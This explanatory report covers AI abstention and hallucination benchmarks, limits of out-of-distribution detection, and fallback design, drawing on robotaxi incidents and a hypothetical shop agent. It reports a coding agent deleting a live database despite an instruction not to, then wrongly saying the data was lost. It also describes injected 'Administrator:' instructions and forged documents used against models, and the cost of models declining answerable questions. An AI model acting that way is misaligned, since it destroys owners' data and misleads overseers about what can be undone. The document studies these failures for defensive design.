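*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had a false premise, some were matters of opinion, and others left out essential information. For instance, a dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A reply counted as declining if it expressed doubt, pointed out the problem or said "I don't know". Another language model marked the replies, and its verdicts matched those of human markers on 88% of a sample.

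The models declined to answer almost every question in one set of well-known mysteries, but almost none in a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, as versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about equally well on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and it did so even in mathematics, where reasoning models are strongest. When the researchers removed the background from ordinary maths problems and left only the final question, the reasoning models often made up the missing figures. Their working often included doubts that they left out of the final answer.

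Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that rewards a correct final answer. Results from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage, support this, because the models abstained less often after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved but don't report it in their answers. This is fairly good news for designers, because bringing out information a model already has is easier than supplying what it lacks. In AbstentionBench, even a plain instruction listing when to decline raised abstention without causing many more needless refusals.

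*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four models on five kinds of unanswerable question, using 389 questions made by altering 100 school arithmetic problems. The examples below show what each kind might look like at the shop.

| Kind of question | Equivalent at the shop | Recognised as unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The total for three chairs, with no price | 92–95% |
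| Fabricated evidence | A saving worked out from a survey that never took place | 78–90% |
| Value nobody can know yet | Next year's sofa sales | 36–74% |
| Invented thing | The weight of a sofa that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Impossible premise | The cost of delivering minus four sofas | 7–8% for three models, 47% for the other |

When a problem had an impossible premise, most of the models did the arithmetic and returned a number. The prompt may have encouraged this by requiring a final numerical answer in a fixed format. But the same requirement applied to the problems with missing information, which the models nearly always caught, so the format can't be the whole explanation. The model that reached 47% was the smallest and weakest of the four. Golsefid used another language model as the judge and didn't compare its marks with a person's, so small differences in the table mean little.

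### Things that do not exist

A customer who asks when the shop's "storm guarantee" runs out presumes that the guarantee exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured how much such a presumption affects a system's replies. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Octave of Florian", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The replies are easy to mark because any description of these invented things is false.

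They then either asked whether each thing existed or went straight to asking what it meant, when it began or where it happened. The table gives the share of replies that treated an invented technical term as real.

| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
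| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash could usually tell that a term was invented when asked whether it existed, but it made about seven times as many mistakes when the question assumed that the term existed. The shop might therefore have its agent check separately whether a guarantee exists before answering any question about its terms.

In the two rows for GPT-OSS, the model invented less when it reasoned for longer, which complicates the finding that reasoning makes models worse at declining. However, at the medium setting it sometimes ran out of space before answering, and Jung and Gonen left those attempts out. If the excluded attempts were mostly hard cases, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

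The shop's customers will rarely ask about things invented for a test, but they may well ask about obscure products. Jung and Gonen found that how often a model declined to answer about invented names correlated with how often it declined on rare real names (0.78), and much less with how often it declined on common ones (0.31). Invented names are therefore a fair way to test how a model handles rare knowledge, which is otherwise hard to test in bulk.

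When a model declines, the rest of its reply can still be wrong. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had declined and found a false statement about something related in 11 of them. For example, an agent could correctly tell a customer that the shop has no storm guarantee, then offer her a flood guarantee that doesn't exist.

### When the test gives itself away

A model that declines every unanswerable question may only have learned to recognise test questions. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed 960 questions from public quizzes with 240 program-generated ones designed to have no supported answer, such as who created a mural for a town that doesn't exist. They tested nine open models of up to 24 billion parameters on 1,080 of the questions. One, Qwen3-8B, declined all 213 unanswerable questions in that set.

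Meng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that used only letters and words, with no knowledge of the world. Given one unanswerable question and one ordinary one, it picked out the unanswerable one 98% of the time. Words such as "observatory" and "festival" helped it identify the invented questions. Qwen3-8B may have used the same clues, which a real customer's question about mattresses wouldn't contain.

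### Current models

Most of these studies used models that their makers have since replaced. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a more up-to-date test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, even though the company had since removed questions that had become too easy.

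Much of that gain comes from knowing more. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, so a score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. So it gives a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The rate is 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't have known many of the answers. Gemini 4, with a rate of 4%, must also answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Three settings of Fable take the top three places, the lowest with a score of 64, and Gemini 4 would score higher than that if it got more than about 65% of the questions right.

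The shop might still prefer Gemini 4. A right answer saves the shop $4 and a wrong one loses it $36, so errors matter far more to it than they do in the test's scoring. Fable 5.2 would lose the shop about $116 per 100 questions of this difficulty (79 × $4 − 12 × $36). If Gemini 4 got half of them right, it would make two errors and save the shop $128 overall. The real figures would differ, because this ignores any harm from partial answers and the agent would be looking things up in the shop's files, but a buyer who went by the published ranking could choose the wrong model.

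Developers also publish their own figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, shows that the model rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. On factual questions in several languages, 12.1% of Mythos Preview's responses were wrong and 55.2% stated that it was unsure.

Published hallucination rates can change without any change in the model. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had cut its published rate for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 4.2% to 2% on the day the model launched, and its rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the revised figures were its best estimate of the available models' performance. Within hours, Sol's published rate had gone from about three times Astra's to almost five times, and OpenAI later changed the figure again.

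On some questions, models have almost stopped making up answers. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life, so that he could check the answers himself, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family, made nothing up. But the test was narrow, since it covered only one person's biography and included no questions with false premises.

The older findings therefore hold only in part. Models now know far more and some decline far more readily, so the 2025 failure rates are out of date. But the most accurate model is still not the one that guesses least, and false premises still mislead recent models. Longer reasoning now seems to do little harm. Between its "high" and "max" settings, Fable 5.2's accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, while its hallucination rate stays between about 57% and 59%. The effect of reasoning training is harder to check, because that requires comparing a current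 model with a copy from before the training.

### What each signal misses

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. Meng and colleagues asked their nine models for a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with every answer. Qwen3.5-9B, which had the best overall score, was right on half the questions it answered. Its stated confidence was off by 48 percentage points on average, about as far off as if it had claimed 98% every time.

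Stated confidence and the decision to decline both depend on the prompt. Llama-3-8B declined 11% of the unanswerable questions in Know2Guess under the standard instructions and 73% under a shorter version, though it also gave slightly fewer correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier evidence that further training can improve stated confidence, so these results aren't a fixed limit. But the customer's message is part of the prompt too, and a fraudster can write it to sound official.

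Another signal is how much the answers vary when the agent is asked the same question several times. Suppose the agent answers the mattress question ten times, giving thirty nights four times, sixty nights three times and no returns three times. Semantic entropy measures this variation by adding up −*p* log₂ *p* over groups of answers with the same meaning, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. Here it is about 1.57, which suggests that the agent is guessing. It would be zero if all ten answers were sixty nights.

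Comparing repeated answers can reveal a missing fact when no guess is much more likely than the others, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the training text contained many shops that offer sixty nights, the agent may wrongly say sixty every time, and the shop will have paid for ten answers without detecting the error. A forged policy makes this worse, because all ten answers will follow the forgery.

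Researchers can also look inside the model. The classifier that An and colleagues used to choose their training examples is a simple formula called a probe. In one version, it takes the activity in the network's last layer just before the model starts to answer, written as a list of numbers **x**, and estimates the chance that the answer will be right:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*)).

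Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. Questions for which **w**·**x** + *b* is zero lie on a flat boundary, and the probe's confidence increases with a question's distance from it. An and colleagues found that, far from the boundary, the questions the model could answer separated cleanly from those it couldn't. Near the boundary, the two groups overlapped in what the researchers call a gray zone.

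A probe can detect uncertainty that a model leaves out of its answer, which may make it the most promising signal for reasoning models. But it helps least with borderline questions, and it has to be trained on questions with known answers. Something false that a model has learned confidently may also look much like something true inside the model. Most businesses can't use a probe themselves, because companies that license a model usually see only its text.

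If the agent searches the shop's files for "mattress" and "unwrapped" and finds nothing, it has further evidence of its ignorance that doesn't depend on its confidence. Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps chatbots reject invented terms, probably because the search finds nothing. They warn that searches for rare things may return a few misleading matches, and that search may work less well in languages other than English. A fraudster can also supply the missing document himself, so the agent has to check where a document came from.

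Crafted inputs can defeat any signal that depends on what the attacker writes. Even crude ones can lower a model's accuracy. Golsefid left arithmetic problems unchanged but added contradictory instructions, from mild suggestions to lines beginning "Administrator:". As the instructions became more forceful, all four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy, though the two strongest did so only at the highest level. Golsefid did not adapt the instructions to a model's replies, as a determined attacker would.

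### The limit on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs compares each new input with the training data and flags it if the two are too different. For example, it might flag an infrared photograph if the system was trained only on ordinary ones. Developers have to build the detector from familiar examples alone, because they can't collect samples of every kind of unfamiliar input.

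Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, worked out when this is possible. They define a detector's risk as

(1 − α) × (error rate on familiar inputs) + α × (error rate on unfamiliar inputs),

where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as anyone likes to the lowest achievable risk in every situation under consideration. They proved that no method can do this for all possible situations.

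The reason is clearest when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose the message "the cover has torn" might come from someone who bought a sofa or from someone who thinks the shop sells car seats. If 10% of these messages are about car seats, the best policy is to accept them all as familiar and be wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are about car seats, it is best to flag them all, which also gives a 10% error rate. The training data contains only messages about sofas, so it looks the same in both cases. A detector that accepts the message will be wrong 90% of the time in the second case, however many more messages about sofas it is trained on.

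Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to a weaker standard of success, in which the number of examples needed may vary from one situation to another. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input that falls into a gap may be a familiar kind that the sample missed or something new.

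Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes possible if each one is more than a known distance τ from every familiar input. The detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as the training examples accumulate.

The number of examples needed depends on how varied the familiar inputs are. Suppose they fit into *N* cells, each so small that any two inputs in it are within τ of each other. After *n* random examples, the expected share of familiar inputs that fall in cells without an example is at most *N*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. With 1,000 cells and 100,000 examples, this is less than 0.4%. But if inputs have 50 features, dividing each feature's range into just two parts gives about a million billion cells. A guarantee for pictures or text would need far more data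 than anyone has, unless the familiar inputs occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is possible when the groups don't overlap and one of them is spread out smoothly enough. They suggest that real data may have these properties, which would explain why detectors often do reasonably well in practice. Fang and colleagues found that a detector can learn to flag pictures that differ clearly in subject and style from the training pictures, but they don't expect any single detector to work everywhere.

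The shop could therefore expect a detector to catch the infrared photograph. The detector would probably miss the mattress question, which looks like many other questions about returns, and it might miss a forged policy, which a fraudster will deliberately make look real. A detector can also flag an input that the agent would have handled well, such as an ordinary complaint written in rhyme, because an unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

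### The cost of declining too often

The shop could make up for a weak signal by having the agent decline more often, but then honest customers would have to wait for answers that the agent could have given. In Know2Guess, Qwen3-8B declined all the unanswerable questions and also 36% of the answerable ones. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model declined 94% of the unanswerable questions and fewer than 4% of the answerable ones, so Qwen3-8B declined far more answerable questions for a gain of only six percentage points on the unanswerable ones.

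However, that 36% overstates the problem, because Meng and colleagues counted a decline as unnecessary whenever the question had an answer, even if the model didn't know it. Only 54% of the answers Qwen3-8B gave were right, so many of those it withheld would probably have been wrong.

At the shop's prices, answering pays only if the agent has more than a 90% chance of being right, so refusing can be worthwhile even when the withheld answer was probably correct. To judge whether the agent is too cautious, the owner therefore needs to know how many of the withheld answers were right as well as how often it declines.

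Jung and Gonen come closer to measuring this, because they also asked about real things that appeared at least 500 times in their document collection. The models that invented least, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more of these questions, so they invented less partly because they were reluctant to answer in general. Some of those refusals were reasonable, though, since a common concept may have no date or place of origin.

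A model that learns when to decline can reduce its errors with only a modest loss of success. In Arora and colleagues' mathematics experiment, errors fell sharply while the success rate dropped by only 3.1 percentage points. Caution does more harm in other settings. An assistant that declines every difficult medical question may look safe in a test of false answers while withholding useful advice from people who have nobody else to ask.

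### A test with matched questions

Asking the same questions with and without the information needed to answer them could settle much of the dispute. A shop would choose 1,000 questions that each depend on one passage in the agent's files. Testers would ask each question twice, once with the passage in place and once after removing it. The wording would stay the same, so the agent couldn't use it to detect whether the passage was missing.

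The testers would count any definite answer as a guess if the passage had been removed. If the passage was in place, they would count a refusal as needless only if the agent answered correctly when they then insisted on an answer. They would compare the signals at the same coverage, for example on the 600 questions out of every 1,000 that each signal scored as safest.

The same test should include a new line of products, with the threshold fixed before the first customer asks about those products. A separate team, seeing only what a customer sees, would then spend 20 hours trying to get wrong answers that pass the threshold. Several shops would need to take part, using current models from different companies.

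If a signal kept errors below 5% on both the missing passages and the new products, it would be good enough for designers to use with honest customers. Marking 1,000 answers would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, small enough to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. If the attackers still got wrong answers past the threshold within an afternoon, the critics would be right about fraud, and the shop would have to limit what the agent can pay out regardless of its confidence.

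## Whether stopping or handing over is safe

The furniture shop's agent can use a signal of its own ignorance to decide when to give up on a task, but giving up can also do harm. Suppose a customer wants a firmer mattress, and the agent cancels her order and then becomes unsure which replacement she is entitled to. If it stops there, she has no mattress coming.

Designers can choose from several fallbacks, and each can go wrong in its own way.

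| Fallback | At the shop | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | The agent says it has no policy on unwrapped mattresses | A customer with an urgent problem gets no help |
| Ask | It asks for the missing digit of an order number | A fraudster gives a false answer |
| Undo | It restores the order it cancelled | The warehouse has already sold the last mattress |
| Run with fewer powers | It answers questions but can't pay refunds | Refunds that the shop owes pile up |
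| Pass to another model | A smaller model takes over | The smaller model knows even less |
| Call a person | A clerk takes the case | The clerk is busy, or trusts a misleading summary |
| Stop | The owner switches the agent off | Customers can't reach anyone |

A confidence threshold can determine when a fallback starts, but a good fallback must also meet four other conditions. The system must be able to reach it from the state it is in when something goes wrong. For example, handing over to a clerk is useless if the handover needs the network connection that has just failed. The fallback must also be safe in that situation and have enough capacity when many systems use it at once. Finally, someone must have tested it, because a fallback that rarely runs can be broken for years before anyone notices.

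### Systems that may stop and systems that must keep working

Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, usually by stopping it. A train, for example, is normally safe once its brakes are on. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, so its builders duplicate the parts it can't fly without.

Many systems can stop safely in some situations but not in others. A driverless car can shut down once it is parked, but on a motorway it has to keep steering until it reaches somewhere safe. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, gives the example of a car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup supply to come to a safe stop.

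The shop's agent can stop between conversations without much harm, but not halfway through a mattress exchange. The shop could have the agent reserve the new mattress before cancelling the old one. If the agent stopped at any point, the customer would still have at least one mattress on order, and a clerk could finish the exchange in the morning.

Driverless cars provide the best evidence on fallbacks, because they fail in public and their operators must answer to regulators. Their main fallback is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A Level 4 car, which drives itself in set circumstances with nobody ready to take over, has to reach that condition on its own. It may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic before stopping, or return to its depot.

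The right choice depends on where the vehicle is and what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once.

A minimal risk condition doesn't necessarily carry the lowest possible risk. Stanford CIS (2022) separates the condition a car can attain, given the limits of its driving software, from the condition people can reasonably expect, which makes no allowance for those limits. A car that stops in the middle of a junction because its software can't work out how to cross may have attained the first but not the second. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum standard to the definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that simply pauses in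 live traffic where a human driver wouldn't may not deserve to be called Level 4.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this impact as a side collision, so it chose to pull over.

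Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the timing from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see it pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car detects wheel slip and begins slowing down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the check for wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff connected within seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if it blocks the road. He suspects that public anger over earlier robotaxis blocking traffic helped lead the designers to have the car move so soon.

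Pulling over is often safer than stopping in a traffic lane, where the car can cause another crash. But to choose correctly, the Cruise car had to identify what it had hit, and its perception system had lost track of the pedestrian just before the impact. A simpler rule, such as staying still after hitting anything that might be a person, would depend less on perception.

The investigators identified no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken parts would not have revealed the problem. Ordinary driving probably wouldn't have either. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a maker of ordinary-sized driverless cars to complete 50,000 miles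 of testing in each of two phases before applying for commercial use. At Cruise's estimated rates, 50,000 miles would have at most a 0.5% chance of including such a collision, so testers have to stage one in simulation or with a dummy.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and wrote an update that would have kept the car still after the crash. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. When Cruise published the outside review, it acknowledged that the DMV's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, later announced a consent order with Cruise over incomplete crash reports.

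### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and cars waited in the road for replies.

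SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. It also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The city's emergency staff also had to wait to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold.

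A single car that pauses for a few seconds to check a dark junction does little harm. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they worked in smaller outages. But a blackout affects every car in an area at once, so a company that staffs for an average day's requests will be short of staff during one.

Smith raised other possible causes before Waymo explained what had happened. The outage might have cut communications, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have sorted the requests badly. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order. Waymo's explanation points to the backlog, but at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how many remote staff it had per car or how long the cars had obstructed traffic. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether more staff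 would have been enough.

Waymo's first remedy was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks Waymo once thought necessary. The change may not help in other kinds of emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

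### New failures and new rules in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at about the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). A passenger interviewed for City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* said that trucks had sped past on both sides and that the car's emergency call system was useless. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

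Police blamed a "system failure" and were still looking for its cause when Reuters (2026) reported the incident. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, the safety stops put the cars' passengers in danger.

A company can also restrict where a fleet drives instead of stopping it. Waymo took all its robotaxis off highways on 19 May 2026 but kept them working on ordinary streets (The Next Web, *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*). The cars had driven into highway construction zones 13 times. A recall report filed with NHTSA (2026) shows that on 16 June Waymo began installing a repair that made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down near these zones. Highway service began to resume on 25 June.

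In November, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways for driving into work zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A few days later, it issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

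Taking the cars off freeways removed the hazard before anyone fully understood the fault. Waymo's mistake seems to have been restoring freeway driving too early, after an inadequate repair. A shop that switches off its agent's refund tool after a fraud must also decide when to restore it, and could first require the repaired agent to withstand new attacks. But taking a power away can also do harm. Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If that holds on freeways, some passengers may now be making the same trips at greater risk.

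Regulators have begun to set limits on response times. Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. During the blackout, one caller waited 53 minutes. Companies must also order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report vehicle immobilisations.

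California previously counted disengagements, the times a test driver switched off the automated system. The total included precautionary and routine interventions, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* concludes that the total gave no meaningful insight into safety. The new reports instead cover system failures that force a test driver to take over.

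The United Nations adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation is built around safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate. Possible end states in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

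SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the regulation from April, identifies a gap in the reporting rules. Companies would have to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one, but not a car that reached it in an unsafe place. For example, a robotaxi that stopped smoothly but blocked the doors of a fire station might not be reported.

### Agents that change live data

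A software agent can cause similar trouble by stopping halfway through a change, or by making a change that nobody can reverse. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission.

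The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and got it back, which shows why an owner shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of whether its mistakes can be undone. Replit apologised and began to separate customers' test databases from their live ones automatically. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, even if the model disobeys an instruction like Lemkin's.

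*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, lists several controls of this kind. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Other controls check an action before and after it happens, reverse it if necessary, and let a person approve it or take over.

The shop can match these controls to how hard each action is to reverse. The agent may add a note to an order freely, since a clerk can delete it. When the agent cancels an order, the shop can hold the goods for 24 hours before releasing them. Sending a customer's address to someone else can't be reversed, so the agent shouldn't be able to do it.

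Backups need similar care. If the shop copies its database once a night, a deletion could destroy up to a day of new orders, or half a day's on average. The agent also must not hold a password that can delete the copies. Even a complete backup can't bring back money that has left the shop's account, so refunds need their own limit.

### A weaker model, and a fast halt

Another kind of fallback is to send a request to a weaker model, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The user can still get an answer, but from a model less able to help with something dangerous.

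Handing over to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from the stronger model's abilities. It is much less useful when the problem is missing knowledge, because a weaker model is even less likely to state the shop's mattress policy correctly. A backup model also has to be available when the main one isn't. If the shop rents both from the same company, one outage could disable both.

The most important measure of a complete stop is how long it takes. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safety measures describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act.

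Suppose a fraudster's script gets the shop's agent to pay an $80 refund every ten seconds, or $480 a minute. If the shop responded at the speed OpenAI did in September, taking 15 minutes to notice and two and a half hours to stop the work, it would lose about $79,000. If the owner instead gave the order to halt after those 15 minutes, and the halt took 35 seconds, the shop would lose $7,480. It would lose $7,200 of that before she gave the order, so with a halt that fast it would gain most from faster detection. The monthly ceiling of $2,000 on refunds without a matching record would limit the loss further, even if nobody noticed the fraud.

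### People as the fallback

Companies often describe a person as the last line of defence, but that person's powers may differ greatly between systems. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which someone steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which someone only gives information or advice. A remote assistant can look through the cameras and confirm that an object in the road is an empty bag, but can't brake to prevent a crash, because the car still does all the driving.

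Even someone sitting in the driver's seat needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulated self-driving car, travelling at 70 mph, to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for those who were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels half a mile.

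The drivers were under no time pressure, and many would probably react faster in an emergency. But after resuming control, they would still have to understand what is happening around them. A design that gave every driver six seconds would still have allowed too little time for about half of those who were reading.

A shop clerk has more time to respond than a driver at 70 mph, but may also stop paying attention. If 198 of the last 200 refunds that the agent passed on were genuine, the clerk may start approving them without looking. The shop can check by adding fake claims to the queue. If clerks catch only 40 out of 50, one bad claim in five is getting past them.

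Handing over to attentive clerks can still fail if too many conversations reach them at once. The shop has about 110 conversations an hour, and suppose its clerks can handle 44 of them. That is enough while the agent handles most questions itself. If the order database fails and the agent hands over every conversation, the queue grows by 66 an hour. After two hours, 132 customers are waiting, and the last of them will wait three hours for a reply.

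Doubling the number of clerks would solve this, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It would be cheaper to reduce the number of cases that need an immediate answer. NIST's *Manage* recommends considering partly automated or non-automated alternatives to AI functions. During an outage, the shop could offer a plain web form that records a refund claim and promises a reply by the next evening. The form could take a thousand claims as easily as ten. It wouldn't help a customer whose new bunk bed had just collapsed, so clerks would need to take such calls first.

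### Breaking the refund agent on purpose

The shop can test its fallbacks by fault injection, a form of chaos engineering, on the same working copy that its testers attacked. (The results below are invented.)

| Fault | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order database stops responding | The agent answers general questions but pays no refunds | Correct in 48 of 50 runs; in 2, it guessed an order date and paid |
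| The refund tool pays, but its confirmation gets lost | The agent checks the payment log before trying again | Paid twice in 9 of 50 runs |
| The main model becomes unavailable | A smaller model takes over, without the refund tool | It took over in 4 seconds but could still pay refunds |
| 300 cases reach the clerks in one hour | Urgent cases go first, and other customers get the form | The form never appeared; the last customer would have waited nearly 6 hours |
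| The owner orders a halt | No conversation can use the refund tool | New conversations lost it in 20 seconds, open ones in 11 minutes |

Each fault exposes a weakness that ordinary questions would have missed. To prevent double payments, the shop gives every refund a unique number, and the tool rejects any number it has already paid. The tool also doesn't pay if it can't read the order records itself, so the decision is no longer the agent's. The halt now works at the tool instead of in each conversation, so it also applies to open conversations.

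The shop then repeats every test. Even if the repaired agent completes another 50 runs without a failure while the database is down, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 6%, so the tool's fixed rules remain the better protection.

Faults also occur together. The San Francisco blackout disabled traffic lights and mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), when the cars most needed to reach their remote staff. The five faults in the table make ten pairs, few enough for the shop to test them all. It might find, for example, that the halt command travels over the same connection as the order database, so the owner can't stop the agent when the database is down.

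The test copy can't show how real clerks will behave on a busy day, so the shop needs a drill on the live system. On a quiet Tuesday morning, it could switch off the agent for one customer in ten and send those conversations to the clerks without warning them. Some customers would wait longer, so the owner would set a limit in advance, such as ending the drill if anyone has waited 15 minutes.

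## What stays unexamined when nobody attacks the system

Suppose the furniture shop had switched its agent on without first running the attacks and staged faults. Six months later, refunds look normal and few customers have complained. The owner has learned something from about 240,000 conversations without an obvious disaster, but nearly all of them came from honest customers asking ordinary questions on days when everything was working.

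### What the owner doesn't know

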